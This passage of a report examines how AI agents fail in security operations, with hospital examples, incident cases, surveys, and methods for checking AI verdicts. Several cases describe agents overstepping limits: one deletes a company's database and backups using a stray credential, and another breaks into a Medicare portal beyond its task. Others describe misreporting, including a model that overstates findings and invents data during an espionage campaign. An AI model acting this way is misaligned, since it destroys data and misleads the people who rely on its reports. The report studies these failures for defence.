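Nobody had checked whether the website was up to date before connecting an agent to it. A test of the agent might not have revealed the problem either, because the errors occurred only in the two or three days after a clinic changed its hours, such as for a sudden closure, when people most needed the right answer.

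Security agents also depend on lists that go out of date, including lists of current employees, approved suppliers and planned maintenance. If the hospital ends a technician's contract on Monday but nobody updates the supplier list until Thursday, an intruder using the technician's account on Tuesday will look legitimate to the agent.

An outdated list also led to a privacy breach at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, in 2024. Otter's AI note-taking agent joined a physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed what they said about seven patients, and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation. Bettelheim reports that some of them no longer worked at the hospital. The agent apparently worked as designed, but nobody had removed former staff from the invitation or stopped a recording tool from joining a confidential meeting.

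### A database deleted in nine seconds at PocketOS

The most destructive of these failures happened outside healthcare. An agent at the software company PocketOS was working in a developer's environment, where programmers write and test code. It found an apparent fault in the settings or in a credential (a password or digital key that lets software into a system). While trying to fix it, the agent deleted the company's entire customer database and its backups in nine seconds.

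This account comes from Vallas, an executive at Goldilock Secure, which sells equipment for physically disconnecting systems. He argues that software limits alone cannot contain an agent and that companies also need physical disconnection, a conclusion that benefits his employer. By his account, the agent found a credential in an unrelated file, and that credential allowed far more than it should have. Nothing stopped the agent from running a destructive command on the live database, and it could also reach the backups. Tighter permissions or a separately protected backup might have prevented most of the damage without any special equipment.

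Vallas describes the agent's access in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage the agent has legitimate access to the live database and its backups, and in another it gets in with the credential from the unrelated file. If the access was legitimate, the company had given the agent too much power. If the agent picked up a credential that nobody had meant it to use, it also went beyond its task, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Vallas says the debate since has mostly been about who should bear responsibility, and he does not explain how the company discovered the loss.

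Nine seconds is too short for anyone to notice a mistake and intervene. A hospital that plans to have an analyst supervise an agent by watching its actions on a screen would have the same problem, because the analyst could read what the agent had done only after it had finished.

A security agent could easily misread a fault in this way, because broken software and an attack can look alike. If a dispensing server stops responding, an intruder may have disabled it, or it may have run out of disk space. An agent that assumes there was an intruder might wipe the server and reinstall it. If the real problem was a full disk, the server would work again, which might seem to confirm the agent's diagnosis, but the night's drug orders would be lost.

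### Invented findings in an espionage campaign

Attackers have trouble with unreliable AI output too. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, claiming to have obtained login details that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery.

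The attackers had to check Claude's claims before relying on them, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic described the errors only with the words "frequently" and "occasionally", so readers can't calculate an error rate from its report. It was describing its own product, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its model makes things up.

An attacker quickly finds out that a stolen password is false because the login fails, but a defender may get no such signal when an agent's report is false. If an agent reports that it has disabled an intruder's account and the account still works, nothing visible happens until the intruder uses it again, and the analyst who reads the report may close the case before then. An agent in the university SOC created a milder version of this problem when it invented a web address.

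### Five kinds of failure

These cases involve different products and tasks, but each has a likely equivalent in a hospital SOC. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical version of each case on the medication-dispensing server.

| Kind of failure | Recorded case | Possible equivalent on the dispensing server |
|---|---|---|
| Silence taken for safety | Erlanger | No further alerts arrive after the first, so the team assumes the intruder has left |
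| Stale data | Rush | The supplier list still includes a technician who has left, so the agent accepts a login from his account |
| Work beyond the assigned scope | Medicare portal | The agent cannot open the server's logs, so it finds a stored password and enters another system |
| Destructive fix for a misread fault | PocketOS | The agent mistakes a full disk for sabotage and wipes the server |
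| Success claimed without proof | Espionage campaign | The agent reports that it has disabled the manufacturer's account, but the account still works |

The empty log searches in ALERT-BENCH were also mistaken for evidence of safety, as was the lack of output from the monitoring software at Erlanger.

These kinds of failure can overlap, and one can lead to another. The PocketOS agent may have gone beyond its task before it deleted anything. In a security operations center (SOC), an agent could read an outdated maintenance list, decide that an intruder's script was approved work and report the case as solved. An investigator who looked only at the final report would see an unproven claim of success and might never find the outdated list that caused the mistake.

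People notice some kinds of failure much sooner than others. A deleted customer database is hard to overlook for long. The Medicare break-in left records, but OpenAI took almost two months to find them. At Erlanger, the discovery depended on the nurse becoming visibly unwell at work, which would not have happened to a thief who sold the drugs instead of using them.

None of these cases involves a false alarm in which an AI disconnected a healthy hospital system or accused an innocent nurse. This is poor evidence that such errors are rare, because a hospital would probably treat a mistaken accusation as a confidential staff matter and could record a mistaken disconnection as an ordinary computer fault.

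### Why the cases give no failure rate

A recorded case proves that a failure can happen. To work out how often it happens, someone would need to know both how many failures there were and how many times the software could have failed. Published cases give neither number. If a fraction *c* of all failures becomes public, then *k* published cases imply roughly

*k* / *c*

failures in total. One published case would mean about two failures if half of them became public, and about a thousand if only one in a thousand did. Nobody knows *c* for software that detects drug theft.

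More than 1,500 US hospitals use ControlCheck, the main competitor to Sentri7, and about 700 use the group of products that can include Sentri7's theft detection, according to figures the two companies gave CBS News. Only one failure at these hospitals is publicly known, but US hospitals do not have to disclose that they use this software or report its malfunctions to anyone. They must report lost or stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but those reports are confidential and do not have to mention any AI involved.

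The Erlanger failure became public because Tennessee routinely releases its disciplinary orders against health workers, and the order against this nurse happened to mention Sentri7. Three specialists in preventing drug theft said they had never seen a public record of such a failure before. David Rastall, a neurologist and AI researcher at Johns Hopkins, warned that this secrecy lets hospitals hide errors instead of fixing them, so the same error can happen again elsewhere. If Smith is right about operating rooms, for example, hundreds of other hospitals could have the same weakness and no way to learn of it from Erlanger.

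Since the Medicare breach, Australia has started to consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents. For now, companies there decide for themselves whether to disclose them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a law, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, but the one on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Some coverage nevertheless describes mandatory reporting as already decided.

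The recommendation gives two examples of what should be reported, which are misaligned behaviour, in which an AI pursues something its makers did not intend, and cyber incidents caused by agents. These clearly cover a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal. They less clearly cover a hospital whose monitoring software failed to raise an alarm, although the recommendation does not limit reporting to these examples.

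Public catalogues fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, with six reports attached. But a catalogue can include a failure only after someone notices and publicises it, so it will contain more break-ins and deleted databases than alerts that an AI wrongly closed and nobody reopened.

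## Surveys and field data on how AI is used and checked

Surveys reach hundreds of organisations, including some whose AI failures never become public. But most surveys record whether an organisation uses AI, how confident its managers are, or whether they think the AI was worth having. A few studies use work records to measure how fast analysts close cases. No published survey of hospitals or SOCs seems to have measured how often the AI was correct.

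### Agents on the hospital help desk

Semperis, which sells protection for login systems, had the research firm Censuswide survey 1,100 IT and security professionals in several industries. Among healthcare respondents, 29% were using AI agents to handle security-related help desk tickets and 60% planned to do so within a year, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*.

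The 60% is probably too high as a forecast. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents ran their SOC on cloud services and 34% expected to do so a year later. For three years in a row, more respondents planned that move than made it.

Only 27% of Semperis's healthcare respondents were confident of a full recovery if an AI agent exposed administrator credentials, which control everyone else's access. TechTarget calls them "confident" in one place and "very confident" in another, and the stricter wording would exclude people who were only fairly confident. If about 100 of the 1,100 respondents worked in healthcare, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19% and 36%. The figure measures how well people think they would recover from a mistake, so a hospital with a very accurate agent but poor backups should also have little confidence.

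About 66% of the healthcare respondents said that their organisation registers, authenticates and authorises the accounts its AI tools use. Alert triage could be harder in the remaining third. If an AI agent investigates a strange login from an account that belongs to another, unregistered agent, it will have no list to identify the account's owner.

Two later reports also come from companies with something to sell. Imprivata, whose products control staff logins in hospitals, argued in September that agents are spreading through healthcare faster than the rules for governing them. Its chief medical and growth officer warned of a risk to patient safety, Hughes (2026) reports in *Healthcare’s agentic AI boom is outpacing governance*. DNSFilter, which sells web filtering, said in November that healthcare firms rely on AI systems they do not monitor carefully. Providers recognise some of the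 risks, such as staff misusing AI, but do too little to make sure the tools work properly, according to the company's findings as reported by Geller (2026) in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*. That complaint is plausible, but it concerns the hospital's checks and not the AI's accuracy, since an agent that is never checked may still be accurate.

### Confidence without a track record

In a survey of 170 US healthcare IT leaders by Paubox, an email security company, all of them rated their real-time detection of email breaches as good or excellent, yet 58% said attackers had breached their organisation through email in the past two years. Both answers can be true, because a team can detect a breach without preventing it. But since every leader gave a high rating, the ratings can't be used to tell which organisations had been breached. The question was not about AI, though there is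 little reason to expect leaders to judge a newer tool better.

*AI + Healthcare* (2026), from Netskope, which sells security products, reports that 51% of 100 North American healthcare IT leaders feared that AI hallucinations would affect decisions. Such worry is also a poor measure of how often AI hallucinates, because some of those leaders may have seen an AI invent something at work, while others may only have read about it.

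Both companies surveyed leaders, who may see a security team differently from the people in it. Crowley found that 59% of security leaders thought management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. A hospital's chief information officer may similarly misjudge how carefully the night shift reads an agent's reports.

### What counts as evaluating a hospital's AI

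The best figures on checking come from the US government, but they concern patient care, not security. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health IT policy, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. According to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*, the term covers software that classifies individuals or gives them a risk score, for example to predict who will return to hospital or miss an appointment. That definition excludes alert triage but might only just include a program that scores nurses for possible drug theft, although all the examples concern patients.

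Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after deployment, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). The 82% apparently includes hospitals that tested only some of their models, since ASTP adds that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of them. About 58% of all hospitals both used predictive AI and evaluated at least some of it for accuracy.

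In 2023, 61% of surveyed hospitals that used predictive AI models had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own organisation, and 44% had done so for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* contrasts this local evaluation with testing on a generic dataset. The increase from 61% to 82% may overstate progress, because the first figure includes only local evaluations and the second may not.

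The government figures probably overstate somewhat how much testing hospitals do. The 2024 survey covered 2,253 hospitals with a 51% response rate, and hospitals that test nothing may have been less likely to respond.

Local evaluation matters at least as much in security, because a hospital's base rate and normal activity differ from those in a vendor's test data. A hospital that evaluates its predictive AI well still can't simply copy the method in its SOC. It can check a readmission forecast by waiting to see which patients come back, but when an agent dismisses an alert, usually nothing happens afterwards to show whether it was right.

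### What SOCs say they get from AI

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 444 people in security operations centres (SOCs) about AI, and Crowley analysed the results. Of these, 79% used AI, with 36% using it as a defined part of operations and 43% using it outside any defined workflow. The largest groups of respondents came from cybersecurity companies, banking and finance, technology and government, so the figures may not apply to hospitals.

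Crowley says that most of these users lack consistent validation of the AI's output. That may well be true, but the published question covered only whether AI was a defined part of the SOC's operations. A SOC can include an agent in its procedures without ever testing its verdicts, and a careful analyst can check every answer without a defined procedure.

Some of that use also doesn't involve asking AI for a verdict. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a ten-month study of 45 analysts who used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands and make sense of log data, and not to make final decisions. An analyst who asks what a line of code does and one whose agent closes alerts the analyst never sees both count as AI users.

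Another 2026 survey, by SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for rating how well developed a SOC is, asked about the value of AI. It collected answers from roughly 200 SOCs in different regions and sectors between late January and mid-March. About 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and 71% said some value or none, according to The Hacker News (2026). Combining the last two answers may make the result look worse than it is, because a SOC that got some value from a cheap tool might be content.

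The use of AI agents still grew by 118% in a year, and the use of AI assistants by 145%. Growth rates can be misleading without their starting points, because an increase from 5% to 11% of SOCs would give about the same rate as one from 30% to 65%. SOC-CMM also cautions in its *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* that its comparison with the previous year is still relatively short-term.

About 65% of the SOCs used AI products without adapting them. The Hacker News article says this group got the least value because the AI features in each product work separately and don't exchange results. Conifers, which contributed the article, sells a system that connects these features. The explanation could be right, but the article gives no figures for how the satisfied SOCs had organised their AI. SOCs that adapt their tools may also have more skilled staff, who would get more out of any product.

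In a survey commissioned by the security company Rapid7, the research firm Omdia asked 500 security professionals about AI, and 97% reported positive outcomes (Rapid7, *AI is Working in the SOC*, 2026). This result and SOC-CMM's could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because someone who would tell SOC-CMM that AI had delivered "some value" could honestly tell Omdia that the outcome was positive. Respondents could give either answer without knowing whether the AI's verdicts were right. An agent that wrongly dismisses attacks still shortens the queue, and its users may be pleased with it until one of those attacks is discovered.

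Most SOCs don't seem to collect the numbers that would correct such an impression. The metric they report most often is the number of incidents handled, which 70% named in the SANS survey and which has been the most common for ten years. Wrongly closed incidents raise that count as much as solved ones. Crowley is less concerned that AI performs badly than that "no one will know when it does".

### Faster resolution at Microsoft's customers

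Work records are better evidence of speed than people's impressions. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) uses records from Microsoft customers to study Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security analysts. Copilot summarises incidents (groups of related alerts), suggests responses and writes log searches. The researchers, all at Microsoft, matched 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, and compared how long analysts took to resolve 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024.

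Comparing adopters before and after would not be enough, because incidents might have become easier for everyone. The study therefore compared the change among adopters with the change among the others. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the adopters' resolution times before and after adoption, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the times of the matched organisations, then

reduction = 1 − (*A*₁/*A*₀) / (*C*₁/*C*₀).

Before adoption, adopters averaged 58 minutes and non-adopters 53. In the third month, non-adopters took 52 minutes. The estimated 30.13% reduction would bring adopters down to about 40 minutes.

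That estimate applies only from the third month. Adopters were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. The third-month result was barely significant, and its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Bono and his co-authors suggest that organisations need time to learn the tool, which is reasonable but untested.

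The study can't show that Copilot caused the improvement. A SOC with a newly increased budget may buy Copilot, hire analysts and pay for training in the same few months, and the researchers couldn't tell from the records which of these helped. Organisations that expect to benefit most are also the most likely to buy Copilot, and the researchers kept only those that had used it at least 200 times. They acknowledge the first two problems and call the result an association. Bono's later phishing trial avoided them by assigning analysts at random.

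A shorter time also does not mean a better decision. The study measured the time from when an analyst opened an incident until somebody marked it resolved, whether or not the resolution was correct. Suppose an intruder has taken over the manufacturer's account on the dispensing server. An analyst who reads a summary that describes the activity as routine maintenance might close the incident in five minutes, while a colleague who checks with the manufacturer takes an hour and finds the intruder. By this measure, the first analyst would look twelve times as productive. The main analysis also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours. Raising the limit to two days gave a similar estimate, a reduction of about 32%, but the study does not cover the longer investigations that a serious intrusion may need.

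### What analysts do with a doubtful answer

Researchers who work inside a SOC can see whether people check the AI, rather than relying on what people report in a questionnaire. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built after taking entry-level jobs in a university SOC. Two of them handled eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which came first.

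They report a time saving of about 40%, but the order made a great difference:

| Which method came first | Total time by hand | Total time with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (4 tickets) | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
| With the agent (4 tickets) | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |
| All eight tickets | 105 min 8 s | 67 min 41 s | 36% |

The second attempt was usually quicker because the researcher already knew the ticket. Alternating the order should roughly cancel this effect, so a saving of about a third is a reasonable estimate. But the test covered only eight tickets, and the people timing themselves had built the tool.

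In one ticket, an alert reported a possible SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web request. The agent called it malicious, based on the alert's description and the sender's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the server. The researcher reviewing the report told it to look at the actual traffic. The agent then found a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, which had matched a detection rule for the database command REVERSE. It changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

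Asking for the underlying record was more useful than asking the agent whether it was sure, and would have kept a healthy server from being isolated. But the reviewer had a reason to question the recommendation because it was drastic, and a benign verdict would not have given that reason.

Hahn and colleagues observed working analysts for longer. Two researchers joined the security team of a multinational company between July and November 2025, handled alerts themselves, and built AI tools with the staff. Before closing an alert, they often asked colleagues whether it was safe to do so. If nobody could write a good enough log search in reasonable time, the team asked the user what had happened. Replies were sometimes so slow that analysts had to lock an account over what turned out to be a false alarm.

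The company's analysts wanted to be able to question the AI's output. After trying early versions of the tool for finding an incident's root cause, they asked for recommendations they could interpret and for guardrails on the model's output. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use, though this doesn't show whether the tools were accurate. Hahn and colleagues also cite an older study of a different tool, which was built to explain its verdicts. Analysts barely used it and became no more accurate.

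The analysts particularly valued the search-writing tool because richer log data meant they had to contact users less often. One called waiting for users to confirm suspicious activity a "time sink". In a hospital, an analyst who no longer needs to phone the ward will close the alert sooner, but the nurse's answer may have been the only evidence that did not come from the logs.

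## Methods for checking an AI output, and how well they work

Every check compares an AI's output with something else, such as the original logs, another model's opinion or the result of an experiment. A check can catch only errors that are not also in the source it uses for comparison. Phoning the ward is a strong check on an AI's verdict on an unusual login, because the nurse's memory does not depend on the logs. It is much less useful to ask the same model whether it is sure, because the model usually rereads the evidence it misread the first time.

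### Tracing each claim to a log line

The simplest method is to look for the record behind each factual claim in the AI's report. In the dispensing-server example, the agent might write that the manufacturer's account logged in at 2:04 a.m. through the usual remote-access route, and that the outside address is on no list of malicious addresses. An analyst can open the login record, check the account, time and route against it, and look up the address again. If the agent attaches each record's identifier and the exact search it used, ordinary software can rerun the search and compare the fields for every report, without a language model.

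Tracing catches invented and misquoted evidence, such as the false web address in the university SOC. It also catches false claims of success. If an agent reports that it has disabled an account, a short script can check in the login system whether the account still works.

Tracing cannot show that the verdict is right. Every claim in the agent's report could be true while an intruder is using the manufacturer's account. The analyst also sees only the evidence the agent included, and if an intruder has falsified a record, the report will still match it.

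Products differ in how easy they make this. Wei and colleagues built CORTEX so that each search tool returns results in a fixed format and the system logs every call. This lets a reviewer see which search produced which finding, but Wei and colleagues report no test of whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. Tsegai and colleagues went further in AIDA, the triage system they designed after their ALERT-BENCH study. A program with no language model runs every search and writes the result to a ledger that the agents can add to but not change. This prevents an agent from recording an invented search result, though it can still misread a real one.

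### Checking a benign verdict that rests on an empty search

The ledger also shows whether each search found records, ran and found none, or failed. This matters most for benign verdicts, which often depend on a search finding nothing.

Suppose the agent closes the 2:10 a.m. alert because "the maintenance account showed no other activity overnight". It searched the server's log for that account from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. and found nothing. An analyst could check the claim like this:

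| Question | What the analyst finds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search run? | The log program returned no records and no error | The search worked as written |
| Does it return an event that certainly happened? | It does not return the 2:10 script that set off the alert | The search is wrong |
| What does a corrected search return? | The script at 2:10 and the login at 2:04 | The log holds no other activity by the account |
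| Was the server recording all night? | About 400 records every ten minutes until 2:20, then none until 2:50 | Half an hour of the log is missing |
| Does another source cover the gap? | The firewall, which keeps its own log, shows data going to the outside address until 2:45 | The benign verdict is unsafe |

The search failed because the server stores times in UTC, five hours ahead of the hospital's clocks. The agent had actually searched from 8 p.m. to 10 p.m. the evening before. Checking whether the results include the event that triggered the alert exposes this kind of mistake, because any correct search of that account and period must return it. Software can run this check on every alert the agent dismisses, and can also count the server's records to find gaps.

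If the log had been complete and the firewall had shown no further traffic, the analyst could reasonably have concluded that there was no other activity of the kinds these two logs record. A server log that records logins but not file copying can't show whether anyone copied the drug orders.

A search can also run correctly but be too narrow. In a test on a second recorded attack, AIDA investigated a request for a web address that the attacker's scanner had tried only once. It searched for that address and found only the original alert, so it dismissed the alert as harmless. Searching for the sender would probably have revealed the rest of the scan.

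### Asking the model to review its own verdict

Self-review is cheap to add, because the same model simply gets another instruction. Two of the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, used it. Tsegai and colleagues compared the decisions before and after each review:

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct decisions broken | 79 | 132 |
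| Attack alerts caught, before and after (of 225) | 116, then 110 | 121, then 67 |
| False alarms, before and after | 8, then 65 | 16, then 69 |

(Some of these counts follow from the published scores.)

After review, both approaches raised more false alarms and missed more attacks. Greater caution alone can't explain this, because it would have reduced the number of missed attacks. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the review had retrieved no new record, so the model had changed its answer based on evidence it already had.

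The reviews did have some ability to spot mistakes. Self-Refine reversed about 14% of its wrong decisions and 7% of its correct ones, and Chain-of-Verification reversed 21% and 12%. But over 90% of the decisions were correct to begin with, so there were many more to break. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong before the review, and the review reverses a share *R* of the wrong ones and *B* of the correct ones, it reduces errors only when

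*Re* > *B*(1 − *e*).

In ALERT-BENCH, a review would have had to be nearly ten times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one to avoid lowering accuracy. In the example SOC, where 2% of verdicts are wrong, it would have to be 48 times as likely. A system that is usually right therefore needs a reviewer that is very good at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, or one whose objections lead to a new search instead of an automatic reversal.

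These results come from one model, GPT-4.1. A newer model may well review its own output better, but it would still miss any record it had not retrieved. Taking a majority vote among repeated runs has a similar limit. Voting can remove an error that occurs in one run of three, but it cannot correct an error that all three share, such as searching the wrong log.

### How AIDA separates the verdict from the challenge

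AIDA uses three agents, plus the program that runs the searches. For each alert, it works as follows:

1. The Strategist decides what evidence it needs and requests up to five searches.
2. It then commits to a verdict, cites the ledger entries that support it and gives a confidence figure. If it has used all its searches, it must commit on the evidence it has.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the ledger, then looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict or for something specific that is missing. It cannot run searches.
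4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. If something important is missing, it can send the Strategist back, for up to three rounds in all.

The Adversary doesn't receive the Strategist's reasoning because a reviewer who reads an argument may adopt its assumptions. The Strategist commits to a verdict first so that the Adversary has a fixed claim to test.

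In one case, an employee's email account had seven logins in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist labeled this an attack with 0.95 confidence, on the grounds that no person would log in so fast. The Adversary pointed out that none of the logins had failed or come from an external address, and that email programs often reconnect in this way. The Judge agreed and correctly dismissed the alert.

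On the 1,247 ALERT-BENCH alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five approaches. It raised 12 false alarms and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. That share is high only because 18% of the sample came from the attack. If AIDA kept the same error rates in a SOC that received 10,000 alerts, 50 of them from attacks, it would send about 165 to analysts and dismiss one or two of the attack alerts.

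The debate between the agents cut the Strategist's false alarms from 43 to 12, but it did not cause the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly removing a false alarm. It never corrected a missed attack or sent the Strategist back for more evidence, so the Strategist had already caught all 218 of the attack alerts that AIDA caught.

The improvement in recall must have come from the investigation itself. The Strategist's instructions are to try other searches when one finds nothing, and to treat clues inside the alert as possibly the only sign of an attack. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert, a decision that might never be reviewed, and 2.3 before escalating one. Only 10 of its 225 attack investigations included a search that found nothing, compared with at least 97 for each of the five approaches. Four of AIDA's 10 ended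 in a wrong dismissal.

Tsegai and colleagues also removed agents one at a time, using 300 of the alerts:

| Agents used | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge made the system worse, and this was the only statistically clear difference between the full system and the others. When the Adversary had the final say, it raised too many false alarms, much as Self-Refine did. A hospital that can tolerate a few extra false alarms could probably use the Strategist alone, which uses less than a fifth of the tokens. The full system cost about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1.

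The 3.1% miss rate is probably too low, because AIDA's design drew on failures that the researchers had found in the same alerts. They froze the instructions before the final test, but had tuned them on alerts from the same recording. The instructions mention the traces left by scanning tools, and AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scan alerts but only one of the other five attack alerts. Three of its seven misses were hard to avoid, because each log line matched a harmless one except for details such as the time.

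The test on the second recording is better evidence because it included password cracking, remote commands and data theft, and the researchers did not change the instructions. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. This suggests that the design works on more than web scans from one network. But 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 76% to 99%, and both recordings belong to the same family of research data.

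How well AIDA works also depends on the model that runs its agents. With GPT-OSS 120B, extra rounds of investigation corrected seven wrong verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 but made 33 correct verdicts wrong. Even with a strong model, an intruder's false maintenance ticket could mislead all three agents, because they read the same ledger.

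### Reproducing a claimed software flaw

A tester can check an AI's report of a software flaw by installing the same version of the software on an isolated machine, running a proof of concept (a small program or request meant to exploit the flaw), and seeing whether the predicted harm occurs. The tester should also run a harmless version to confirm that the flaw, not a faulty installation, caused the result. Hospitals must run these tests on a spare device or copy, because a successful test may crash the machine.

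By trying to reproduce the flaws an AI reports, testers can identify those that do not exist, however convincing the report, but they will not find flaws the AI missed. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the flaw may appear only with settings the tester did not use.

Outsiders could not repeat the test behind a finding reported in October 2026. Google said that its model Gemini 4 Argon had found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the flaw exposed sensitive personal information and earlier leading models had missed it. The security company Wiz was using the model in a programme that scans critical public infrastructure. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Bruce (2026), in *Google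 says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, also noted that the vendor was unnamed.

Keeping the software's name secret is sensible while a flaw remains unfixed, because attackers could exploit the flaw. Google says that Argon can validate flaws itself, so the claim may well be true. But without the name, a hospital can't reproduce the flaw or even tell whether it owns the software. It has to wait for the vendor to confirm the flaw or issue a fix.

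Reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, show why developers want proof. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*) that more than 15% of curl's security reports used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% while the number of reports doubled, which implies that the team checked twice as many reports to find fewer real flaws. He blamed careless use of AI for many of the reports. Some submitters could not answer questions about their reports and pasted in chatbot replies.

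Report quality then recovered quickly. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that about 15–16% of reports after March 2026 were confirmed as vulnerabilities, although nearly every report showed signs of AI help. He attributed the change mainly to better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. The 2025 figure is therefore a poor guide to current AI, but about five in six reports were still not confirmed.

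*curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the project reviewed 45 findings from an AI tool, confirming five as vulnerabilities and classing 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. In that one, the tool described correct code as dangerous and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Testing the program before and after the change could have revealed this.

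Reproduction would probably have confirmed many of the 36 ordinary bugs, because the program did malfunction. Someone still had to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from them. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague argues that people are better than AI at this judgment because it depends on how an organisation uses the system. She has a commercial reason to say so, since HackerOne runs a platform where researchers report flaws for payment. Her point is still persuasive for hospitals, where the same software error might be trivial on a waiting-room screen and dangerous on an infusion pump.

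According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the software platform GitHub now requires people to validate AI-assisted findings and include a working proof of concept. In the same article, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complains that different people keep reporting the same flaws because they use the same tools. A hospital should not treat ten matching reports as ten separate confirmations, because they may all come from the same tool.

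### Comparing clinical text with the patient record

Claim-by-claim tracing also works on AI-written clinical text, with each claim checked against the patient's record instead of the log. A security team might need this when it uses an AI summary of a patient's chart to investigate possible drug theft. A wrong dose in the summary could make an honest nurse look like a thief or hide a real theft.

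The checker splits the summary into single claims and looks for each one in the record. For example, a summary may include the sentence "The patient received 60 micrograms of fentanyl at 9:40 and has no allergies." Software can compare the drug, dose and time directly with the medication record. The allergy claim is harder to check, because an empty allergy field may mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked. Similarly, an empty log search may mean that an event didn't happen or that it wasn't recorded.

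Some existing checkers retrieve evidence and have a model decide whether it supports a claim, while others need no documents and look for contradictions between several models' answers. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) favours structured patient records and explicit rules, partly because clinicians can see why a claim failed. This approach seems right for doses and dates, but rules work less well on a free-text note such as "pain seems better than yesterday", where the checker has to interpret the wording.

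This comparison catches facts that the AI invented or changed. It misses omissions unless the software also looks for facts in the record that are missing from the summary. It also misses errors that were already in the record, like those in the Mount Sinai study.

False alarms can make even a fairly accurate checker tiresome to use. Suppose a summary contains 40 claims, one of which is wrong, and the checker flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones. It will raise about two false flags per summary, and only about 29% of its flags will point to a real error. A hospital should ask a vendor for both rates, measured on records like its own.

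### Letting the system decline to answer

An AI can also mark a case as undecided when it lacks enough evidence, and pass it to a person. This helps only if the cases it passes on include a large share of its errors. In the example SOC, the AI dismissed 9,756 alerts, five of which came from attacks. If it marked 400 of these as undecided more or less at random, analysts would have to read all 400 and could expect to find 0.2 attacks. If the 400 included three of the five attacks, many SOCs would consider the extra reading worthwhile.

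How a security operations center handles undecided cases matters as much as how the system chooses them. CORTEX has an "Undetermined" category for alerts with insufficient evidence, but Wei and colleagues count it among the outcomes that need no action, along with harmless activity and faulty detection rules. A center that closes all undetermined alerts would treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. These alerts should stay open until someone has found the missing log or asked the person involved.

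Handing doubtful cases to analysts can take up a lot of their time. The university SOC's agent marked 40 of 108 alerts as uncertain, and analysts raised only two of those 40 to malicious.

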